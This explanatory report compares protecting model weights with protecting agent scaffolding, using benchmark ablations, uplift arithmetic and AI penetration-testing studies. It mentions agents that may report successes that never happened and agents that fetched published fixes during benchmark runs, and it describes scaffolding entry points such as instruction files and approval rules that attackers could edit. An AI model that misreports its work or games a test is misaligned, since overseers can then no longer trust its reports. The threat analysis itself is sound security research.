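# Should security effort protect model weights or the agent scaffolding around them?

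## Model weights, agent scaffolding and the security choice between them

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task with many steps, such as repairing a program or searching a network for flaws, with little supervision. It consists of a model, which is a program trained on large amounts of data to produce text in response to text, and ordinary software called scaffolding, or a harness. The scaffolding sends the model instructions, runs the commands the model produces and returns the results. Agents can find security flaws for attackers as well as defenders, so anyone who builds or runs a capable one has to decide what to guard. They could spend money on protecting the files that hold the trained model, protecting the software around it, or checking who uses the running system.

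### Weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the patterns in its data. They normally stay fixed while people use the model. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation. To run the model, a computer also needs powerful chips and the model's architecture (the structure in which the numbers combine). The computer converts text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. It combines these with the weights to produce new tokens one at a time, and turns those back into text. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and the chips can run the model without its developer.

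Most users never hold a model's weights. A hosted model is one that people use over a network while its developer keeps the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said one reason it gives outsiders access through an interface is so that the weights "remain controlled". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers do not release the training data and training software. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

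### Scaffolding

On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and something else has to carry out any tool request it produces. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffold (the instructions, tools and formats the model works from) from the harness (the code that calls the model and decides when to stop), but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is the useful one for security, since an attacker who lacks any of these pieces has to find or write it.

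*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) gives four necessary conditions for code to count as a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change something outside itself; active management of what the model is given to read; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

A system prompt holds standing instructions. In the test software of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the system prompt combines a persona for the agent, notes from earlier sessions, conventions for each tool, facts about the machine and rules of behaviour. Tool definitions specify what the model may request and in what form. A definition for running shell commands, for instance, lists the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Memory consists of files that are kept between sessions.

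The scaffolding also manages the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. Long tasks fill the window, so the scaffolding replaces older material with a summary, which risks losing an early instruction. It can also give part of the work to a sub-agent, which has its own context and returns only its result. Checking steps test whether the work succeeded, and permission rules determine which commands may run without a person's approval.

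Agent scaffolds vary greatly in size. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven. The smallest has a core of about 100 lines, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines. They found that most of the extra code in the commercial products serves safety, convenience and add-ons.

### A failing test, pass by pass

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a code file. The tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Anthropic's documentation page *Agent loop* follows this request through four passes.

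First the scaffolding combines the system prompt, the tool definitions, any earlier conversation and the programmer's request into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with a structured request to run the test command. The scaffolding checks this request against its permission rules before running the command, then adds the output, which shows three failures, to the conversation.

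On the second pass, the model receives this longer conversation and outputs a request to read auth.ts and the test file. The scaffolding fetches them. On the third pass, the model outputs a change to auth.ts and a request to run the tests again. The scaffolding edits the file and runs the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth pass, the model outputs a short report that the bug is gone. The loop ends because this reply contains no tool request.

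The weights did not change during the run. They determined which file to open, what was wrong in it and what to write instead. The scaffolding determined what the model could see and do, and for how long. With a limit of two passes, the run would have stopped before the edit. A patient person could do much of the scaffolding's job by hand, pasting error messages into a chat window and copying the correction back. The same loop would run with a weaker model, but the correction might be wrong.

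The model initiated the second test run as a check, but scaffolding can also make this step compulsory. De Macedo wants this because a model in difficulty tends to produce whatever answer seems to satisfy the request, so an agent may report a success that never happened. Ordinary code that runs the tests and reads the result doesn't have this tendency.

Model weights and scaffolding often sit on different computers. In OpenAI's Codex, as Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the scaffolding runs on the user's machine and the model usually sits behind OpenAI's API. OpenAI publishes the scaffolding's source code. The user's side supplies the tool definitions and most of the instructions, while the server controls the system message and arranges the start of the prompt. Users can also run Codex with a different model by pointing it at any other server that accepts the same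 kind of request.

### Secrecy, integrity and access

An attacker might copy a component, alter it, or use it without permission. A measure that helps prevent one of these may do nothing to prevent the others.

Model weights are much easier to keep secret than scaffolding. They are large files that a developer can keep on a few servers, and most people who work with a model never need to read them directly. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) class scaffolding among the techniques and know-how that exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Someone can pass on a new prompt format in a few sentences. Customers also install much of the scaffolding on their own machines, and even source code that a developer withholds can leak, as Claude Code's did in March 2026.

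Integrity means keeping a component from being altered, and it matters even for software that anyone may read. An intruder who replaced the weights on a developer's servers would change the model for every customer at once, and nobody could detect the change by reading them. Few people can reach the weights, but scaffolding has many more points of entry, some of them intentional. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the agent loads a project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, in every session, so anyone who can write to that file can change what the model reads.

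Tools from outside suppliers make the scaffolding easier to attack. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which must enforce their own limits. The approval rules are also part of the scaffolding, so an attacker who edits them can remove a safeguard without touching the model.

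Control over use depends on where the model runs. Every request to a hosted model passes through its provider's servers, so the provider can demand credentials, watch for abuse, refuse a request or close an account. A paying customer can still misuse the model without stealing anything, which is why RAND treated misuse of legitimate access as a separate problem from theft. Developers have no such control over open weights, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as open to unrestricted use and modification. Scaffolding on a user's own machine also gives the developer little control. Its permission rules protect the user from the agent's mistakes, but they do little to protect anyone else from the user, who can loosen them.

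### The two positions

The case for guarding weights first rests on what they cost to produce and what a thief gains. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes them as the end product of a developer's entire investment, so an adversary who copies them skips the research and can then strip out the safeguards and distribute the result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen weight file works at once, whereas a stolen training method is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. (They also think some methods are more valuable than any single model, because an adversary can reuse them in each new generation.) On this view, scaffolding is a poor target for protection because it is cheap to build and an attacker who cannot get one version will write another.

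The case for protecting the scaffolding starts from the fact that the same weights can do far more with good tools, sensible handling of context and a way to check the output. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) explains that what the model observes, which actions it can take and how the system verifies them all lie outside the model, so an engineer can improve the agent without changing the weights. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) goes further and claims that the harness, rather than the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. That is a slight overstatement, since the model still chooses among the available actions.

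If scaffolding matters this much, securing the weights leaves a good deal of capability unprotected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves warn that scaffolding and prompting techniques are cheap enough for small teams or individuals to amplify models that are already public. AISLE's *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API* argues that compact models in the right harness can do security work that people associate with the largest ones. AISLE sells such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

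*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) calls it a category error to try to secure agents by restricting models alone. It argues that weakening a model deprives defenders of its capabilities but does not hinder attackers who run a harness without guards. This is a good argument against weakening models or withdrawing public ones, but it applies less to protecting weights that are still private, because defenders can keep using a hosted model whose weights are secure from theft.

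Both camps agree that scaffolding is easy to build. One concludes that guarding it is pointless, the other that guarding weights is not enough, and both conclusions could be true. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how much a component contributes to an agent with how much withholding it would hinder an attacker.

### Fallback and uplift

A fallback is the best substitute an attacker can get if denied a given component. Uplift is how much more the attacker can do with the component than with the fallback. Published definitions of uplift differ. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI by the baseline probability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the difference in risk with and without an AI assistant. The choice matters when the numbers are small.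 A rise from 1% to 3% triples the chance of success but adds only two percentage points.

The baseline matters more. Comparing an AI system with no AI shows what AI adds, but an attacker who fails to steal one model will seldom give up AI. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a baseline closer to what a defender needs, which is uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

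Some imaginary figures show why. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts at the same kind of intrusion with each of these combinations:

| Model | Scaffolding | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's private model | Developer's own | 40 |
| Developer's private model | None | 2 |
| Developer's private model | Best free version | 36 |
| Best open-weight model | Developer's own | 15 |

Keeping the developer's scaffolding secret reduces the attacker's successes by 4 in 100, from 40 to 36, because the attacker can download the free version. Successes would fall to 2 with no scaffolding at all, but secrecy can't cause that loss while the free version is available. Keeping the weights secret reduces successes by 25. As ratios, the uplift is about 1.1 for the scaffolding and 2.7 for the weights. If somebody releases a better open-weight model that scores 38 in the developer's scaffolding, the uplift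 from the private weights drops to 2 successes, less than the 4 from the private scaffolding, even though the private weights and scaffolding are unchanged and would be just as capable if stolen.

So the answer depends on what each attacker would use instead. A government with skilled engineers can write its own scaffolding and may want only the weights. A small criminal group may lack the chips to run a stolen frontier model, and its best substitute for the weights could be an ordinary account with the model's provider. If the provider checks its customers poorly, protecting the weights does very little to hinder that group.

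## Separating the model's share of a benchmark score from the scaffolding's

Hypothetical success rates are enough to define uplift, but a defender needs measured ones. These come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. A benchmark score always reflects both the model and its scaffolding, though leaderboards often list only the model's name. To learn how much each contributed, researchers have to test different combinations of models and scaffolding.

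### Swapping one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or swaps one component and holds the rest fixed. To ablate the scaffolding, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in different scaffolding and record the change in the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent completes. To ablate the model, they keep the scaffolding and swap models. They then test for interaction by comparing the scaffolding's effect on one model with its effect on another. If the effects differ, what the scaffolding adds depends on the model, so no single number describes it.

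The smallest experiment that allows all these comparisons runs each of two models in both of two scaffolds, four combinations in all. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the task order, computing environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules the same in every run. They also recommend choosing scaffolds that differ in something that ought to matter, such as how they shorten a long history or recover from errors.

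Chance also affects scores, because a model picks its tokens partly at random and the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. The scores differed by up to 6 percentage points. Researchers who run each combination of model and scaffolding only once can't tell a scaffolding effect of that size from chance, so Liu and Han recommend repeating at least one combination with nothing changed.

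A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also be mistaken for a poor scaffold. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when they used a full adapter.

### A worked example

Suppose an old and a new model each attempt 100 tasks in plain scaffolding and in good scaffolding, with these invented results:

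| | Plain scaffolding | Good scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 20 |
| New model | 40 | 70 |

Good scaffolding adds 10 points to the old model's score and 30 to the new model's. Replacing the old model with the new one adds 30 points with plain scaffolding and 50 with good scaffolding. The interaction is 20 points, whether calculated as the difference between the scaffolding effects (30 − 10) or between the model effects (50 − 30).

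Dividing the whole improvement, from 10 to 70, between the model and the scaffolding requires deciding how to allocate those 20 points. Upgrading the scaffolding first credits it with 10 points and the model with 50, while upgrading the model first credits each with 30. Neither order is more correct, so a common solution is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the two results and credits the scaffolding with 20 points and the model with 40.

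An attacker who loses either the model or the scaffolding loses more points than that part's average credit. With the new model and good scaffolding, the attacker scores 70. Without the new model, the attacker has to use the old one and scores 20, a loss of 50 points. Without the good scaffolding, the attacker runs the new model in plain scaffolding and scores 40, a loss of 30 points. The two losses add up to 80 points, more than the 60 between the best and worst combinations, because the 20 interaction points are counted in both losses.

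These figures depend on the assumption that an attacker without the good scaffold would use plain scaffolding. If a free scaffold took the new model to 65, keeping the good scaffold secret would lower the attacker's score by only 5 points.

### Studies that found large gaps between scaffolds

GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered an experiment on it, recording the predictions and methods before collecting any data. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each ran in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts planned per question.

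In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model reasons and uses tools in a loop. The planner-actor-rater scaffold has one model divide up the task, carry out the pieces and review progress. Planner-then-executor makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly with the ReAct scaffold and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a gap of 28 points. These figures leave out attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap on the same level was 6 points.

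Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolding. The statistical test confirmed that the effect of scaffolding varies between models, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, scored 22.6% on the easier level in the planner-then-executor scaffold, 23 points below its score in its best scaffold. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can. These results suggest that testing a model in only one scaffold can be very poor elicitation.

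ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any gap between ReAct and the others could therefore come from the loop's design, the tools, or both, and Starace regards only the comparison between the other two as clean. In the regression, those two helped Opus almost equally (by 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds), so most of Opus's large gap is between ReAct and the two scaffolds with different tools. The 28 points are still an effect of scaffolding, since tools are part of it. But an attacker who had only the simple loop might close much of the gap by adding a better search tool.

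Gundlach, Brown and colleagues make the strongest statistical case for scaffolding in *Just a Wrapper?*. They analysed 18 models using a public record of accuracy and cost that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026). In the most extreme cases, switching a model from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so these switches cut costs by as much as roughly two years of progress would.

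They also ran a regression to compare how much scaffolds and models explain. It starts from a baseline:

logit(score) = benchmark effect + b × log(cost)

The logit transformation stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve. The baseline explained about half the variance in scores after correcting for the number of predictors (adjusted R² = 0.519). Gundlach and colleagues then added a term for each model to the baseline and, in a separate regression, a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms improved the fit more than the model terms did.

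This is weaker evidence for the importance of scaffolding than it sounds. The regression's baseline already includes cost, so it compares performance at a given cost rather than what an attacker with plenty of money could achieve. Most scaffolds in the data also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues originally ran their general-purpose scaffold on three of the nine benchmarks, and none of the nine covered cybersecurity.

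Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass and state several limits. Their results depend on comparing the other scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, and many would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. The specialist scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to help elsewhere, and the data can't be used to identify which component of a scaffold produced its gain. Gundlach and colleagues still suggest that scaffolding may need as much protection as models, but that inference depends on what attackers could use instead.

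Advocates of scaffolding often cite a gap in scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer repair tasks. Zhang and colleagues take the figures from a leaderboard published by the software vendor Morph. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is almost twice the 4.9 points that separate the six leading models in the standard scaffold. Adding a single search sub-agent raised scores by about 2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

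Some gaps between scaffolds are much larger. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold.

### Studies that found small gaps

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three free harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. With the model fixed, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. Swapping models changed pass rates by 4 to 10 points, but the two models were similar in strength, and 50 tasks are too few to show whether the model or the harness had the larger effect.

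The harnesses differed far more in how many tokens they used. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose harness used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 40 times as many. OpenCode took only slightly more steps, so most of the difference came from using more tokens per step. For an attacker who pays by the token, wasteful scaffolding could make a long campaign unaffordable, even if it finds just as many flaws per hundred attempts.

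METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, checked whether the scaffolds that companies build for their own models beat METR's simpler ones. It compared them by the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR resampled its results many times to see how much chance affected the comparison. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

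METR's test may understate what Claude Code and Codex can do. Both usually work with a person who checks in, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply. METR also ran Codex with the ordinary GPT-5, although the GPT-5-Codex model might work better in it. The token limit is less likely to have held the results down, since quadrupling it for Claude Code barely changed the result.

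Running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro but produced no measurable gain in METR's test. The two comparisons used different tasks and different baseline scaffolds. A claim that Claude Code "adds" some number of points means little unless it specifies the tasks and the baseline scaffold.

Liu and Han's study is the most careful. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines and is the harness Barbaste and colleagues examined. They also repeated runs without changing anything. They kept the agents offline because, in early trials with web access, agents downloaded the published fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts.

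Liu and Han counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to another. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they compared each pair of harnesses on four models, and in eight of the twelve comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

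Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs of Claude Code. It solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Code led by about 2 points on the larger set, but the lead wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An attacker with this model but not Claude Code would therefore lose very little on these tasks by downloading mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines long.

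In one exception, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. One likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, which ended 34 of its attempts. In another, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. Costs differed by less than 10% on some models and by a factor of 3 to 4 on another.

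Most of the large gaps come from comparing a specialist or well-equipped scaffold with a general or bare one. The small gaps come from comparing finished harnesses that each give the model what it needs for the task. The SWE-bench Pro gap fits this explanation only if the standard scaffold there was poor. Building a decent scaffold therefore seems to raise scores a lot, and improving it further seems to raise them much less. If an attacker can download a decent scaffold, keeping a better one secret withholds only the smaller gain.

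### Which parts of the scaffolding help

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, shows that the same change to a scaffold can be valuable or useless depending on the conditions. The control harness kept the full history of the work in the model's context window and stopped when the window was full. The modified harness shortened old tool results as the window filled, intervened when the model kept repeating a failed command, and corrected some predictable mistakes in commands.

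The modified harness solved more tasks when the model had a small context window but made almost no difference to the totals when the window was large. With a window of 20,480 tokens, it raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With 262,144 tokens, the two versions of the harness solved 102 and 101. Results on SWE-bench Pro were similar, with a rise from 31 to 72 out of 316 in a small window and scores of 101 and 99 in a large one.

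Lewis tried the modified harness on three more open-weight models in the small window, and all three solved more tasks. This kind of scaffolding could matter to an attacker who runs such a model on hardware with little memory. But the control was easy to beat because it stopped once its window was full. The modified harness also took about twice as many steps on the 169 tasks, so part of the gain came from extra computing. Lewis ran each task only once per version and tested the changes only together.

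In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested components separately. They started with an agent whose only tool was a command shell. A second agent read records of the first agent's failures, edited the scaffolding, predicted which tasks each edit would fix and reversed edits that hadn't worked. The model stayed the same throughout. After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the share of tasks solved on the 89-task benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%.

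To find out which edits had helped, Lin and colleagues put each new component into the original agent on its own:

| Added to the original agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% |
| Middleware | 71.9% |
| System prompt | 67.4% |
| All four | 77.0% |

The memory held twelve lessons from earlier failures, such as leaving a margin when a task sets a performance target. The new tools included a shell that automatically displayed relevant requirements from nearby files. The middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps, forced a final check before the agent could finish. The new system prompt, 79 lines of general advice, made the agent slightly worse on its own, perhaps because the advice relied on tools and checks that weren't there.

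The three successful additions gained 11.1 points in total when Lin and colleagues tested them separately, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. Several components made the agent recheck its work, and the repeated checks used up time on long tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone reached 63.3%, while the complete scaffold reached 53.3%.

These differences are small. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the middleware's gain of 2.2 points is about two tasks. Lin and colleagues also improved the scaffolding on the same 89 tasks they used to score it. When they moved it unchanged to SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of tasks, compared with 75.2% for the original agent, though it used 12% fewer tokens. Some of the scaffolding's gain was probably specific to Terminal-Bench.

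### Whether the gains carry over to another model

An attacker who copies a scaffold may want to run it with a different model. Lin and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2 with models from three other developers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 6.3, and a small Gemini model gained 5.1. A scaffold that one developer tuned for its own model could therefore make a weaker, freely available model more capable.

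Other scaffolds transfer badly. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a method that automatically builds a harness for each of several models and tests the models on security tasks. The harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 points but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2. Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points with the harness built for it. Training can make a model more dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another.

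Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolding can also change which model looks best. On GAIA, any two models had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under two scaffolds, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. Switching scaffolds raised some models' scores and lowered others.

When a model and its scaffolding depend heavily on each other, a thief who takes only one of them gets a lower score than the original agent did. This interaction, seen in the worked example, makes stealing the weights alone less useful, but it also gives anyone who already has the weights a reason to steal the scaffolding that fits them. None of these studies measured how quickly a skilled attacker could build suitable replacement scaffolding.

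### Why a share of variance is not a share of capability

Some researchers go beyond comparing scores and ask what percentage of the variation between agents comes from models and what percentage from scaffolding. The calculation starts from a grid of scores like the one in the worked example. As Zhang and colleagues set it out, the total variance divides exactly into three parts:

total variance = variance of the models' averages + variance of the scaffolds' averages + interaction

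In the example, the old model averages 15 across the two scaffolds and the new one averages 55. Each is 20 away from the overall average of 35, so the models' part is 20² = 400. The scaffolds average 25 and 45, each 10 away from 35, so their part is 10² = 100. The interaction adds 25, which brings the total to 525. The model accounts for 76% of that total, the scaffolding for 19% and the interaction for 5%.

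If we replace the old model with a strong rival to the new one that scores 38 in plain scaffolding and 66 in good scaffolding, the same calculation attributes about 1% of the variance to the model and about 99% to the scaffolding. The new model still scores 40 and 70, so the scaffolding still adds 30 points to its score. The shares changed only because we compared it with a different model. Sampling very similar scaffolds would have the opposite effect, with nearly all the variance attributed to the model.

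Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 repair tasks and found that the variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. But they chose models that a leaderboard placed close together, and they designed the scaffolds to range from minimal to full. They say the ratio isn't universal and depends on which scaffolds a researcher samples.

*Agents' Last Exam* points the other way. Liu and Han calculate that its scores span 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. A set of twelve models is more likely to include a very good or very bad one than Zhang and colleagues' set of three. Scores also depend on how much weight each scaffold receives. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) scored models across 126 configurations of scaffolding for operating a graphical interface.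 Weighting each method of handling the history equally, instead of each configuration, lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 43.7 to 39.6, though the models stayed in the same order.

Even if the sample were perfectly chosen, a finding that models explain 76% of the variance wouldn't mean that a thief with the weights has 76% of the agent's capability. Variance reflects only what differs between agents. If every scaffold in a study lets the model run commands, that ability explains none of the variance, although an agent without it would fail nearly every task. Variance also squares the effects, which exaggerates the larger one. In the worked example, the model's average contribution is twice the scaffolding's (40 points against 20), but its share of the variance is four times as large.

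A security decision calls for comparing the combinations of model and scaffold that a particular attacker could put together. Zhang and colleagues' scores offer a small example because they include GPT-5.4, whose weights are private, and Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-5.4 scored 3 points higher in the minimal and full scaffolds and half a point lower in the intermediate one. On those tasks, an attacker who already had Kimi K2.6 would have gained at most 3 points by stealing GPT-5.4's weights.

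Moving GPT-5.4 from the minimal scaffold to the full one raised its score by 8.5 points. Keeping the full scaffold secret would deny an attacker those points if they had no free scaffold better than the minimal one. These results all concern software repair, where the two models were already close. The gap between a private model and the best open one could be much wider when the task is to break into a network.

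## Penetration tests with the model or the scaffolding held fixed

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The tester maps the target and identifies the services running on it, tries to get in through a weakness, then uses that access to gain more privileges or reach other machines. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a broad search followed by a deep one, in which the tester keeps deciding which leads to pursue or drop.

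Most tests of AI agents use puzzles rather than live networks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to break into a small, isolated system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The designer makes sure a solution exists, usually by a single route, and the flag shows at once whether an attempt succeeded. A live network may contain thousands of machines, most with nothing to find, so the tester also has to decide where to look, whether a finding is real and when to stop. In the few experiments that allow a comparison, scaffolding makes a much bigger difference on networks than on puzzles.

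### A live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents on the same target, the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks contained about 8,000 connected machines, most of them running Unix-like systems. The ten professionals each received a student-level account, a virtual machine with standard testing tools, and $2,000, and were asked to work for at least ten hours. The agents used the same virtual machine.

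Each finding scored from 1 point (informational) to 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points for technical complexity, meaning how hard the weakness was to detect and exploit. Confirming a weakness without exploiting it scored fewer complexity points. Three entries ran GPT-5 in different scaffolding: Codex, CyAgent (a simple agent from earlier security research), and ARTEMIS (which the researchers built for the study).

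| Scaffolding | Model | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| ARTEMIS | Several | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |

When all three scaffolds ran GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 33.8 points more than CyAgent and 14.6 more than Codex. The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 beat five of them, Codex beat two and CyAgent beat none.

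ARTEMIS's lead over Codex comes almost entirely from its complexity score. On severity, ARTEMIS scored 29 and Codex scored 26. The researchers chose to reward difficult exploits, although ordinary penetration testing favours easy ones. An attacker who wants data or control has no reason to prefer a difficult route, so for that attacker the difference between ARTEMIS and Codex may be smaller than the gap in their total scores. CyAgent trailed both on severity and complexity.

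The best ARTEMIS entry came second overall, behind one professional. It used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Lin, Jones and colleagues attribute its 42-point lead over the GPT-5 version to the models. If they are right, the models had a larger effect than any of the scaffolding differences above. But combining several models is itself a scaffolding decision, and this entry cost $944 to run for 16 hours, compared with $291 for the GPT-5 version, so we can't tell whether the lead came from better models, greater variety or higher spending.

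Each combination also has only one score, and the researchers say their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the scores measure what the agents could find, not whether they could have avoided detection.

### Why the gap nearly vanished on puzzles

Lin, Jones and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. GPT-5 solved 45.9% in CyAgent and 48.6% in ARTEMIS, a difference of about one challenge, which they put down to chance. Changing the model made a much larger difference, with scores in CyAgent ranging from 22.5% for o3-mini to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the university network, by contrast, moving GPT-5 from CyAgent to ARTEMIS nearly tripled its score.

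One reason for the gap is how long the agents kept working. Codex ended its run on the network in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers counted the first ten. Its supervisor keeps a task list and notes, gives each promising lead to a sub-agent with its own instructions, and summarises its progress before starting a new session. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once. A separate module checks whether each finding is relevant and reproducible. Most of this is unnecessary for a puzzle with one small target, because an agent can explore the target in a single session. Restarting Codex whenever it stopped might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers didn't try that.

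A follow-up experiment suggests that GPT-5 had more skill than its score on the network showed. The researchers gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. It found all four at least once. Its main difficulty had been noticing where to look, rather than carrying out the attack.

ARTEMIS also missed some weaknesses because it lacked certain tools. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a machine that they controlled through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS worked from a command line and missed it. The same limitation helped on an older server. The professionals gave up there because their browsers would not load the page, but ARTEMIS got in without a browser.

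Deng and colleagues tested more directly which parts of the scaffolding help on each kind of task. They built an agent, PentestGPT v2, and added its components one at a time while keeping the model, GPT-5.2, fixed. They ran each version on 104 web puzzles from the security company XBOW and on Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice Windows network with five hosts.

| Scaffolding | Web puzzles solved | Hosts compromised |
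|---|---|---|
| Command shell only | 54% | 2 of 5 |
| Security tools and documentation added | 68% | 2 of 5 |
| Planning added | 77% | 3 of 5 |
| Memory added | 85% | 4 of 5 |

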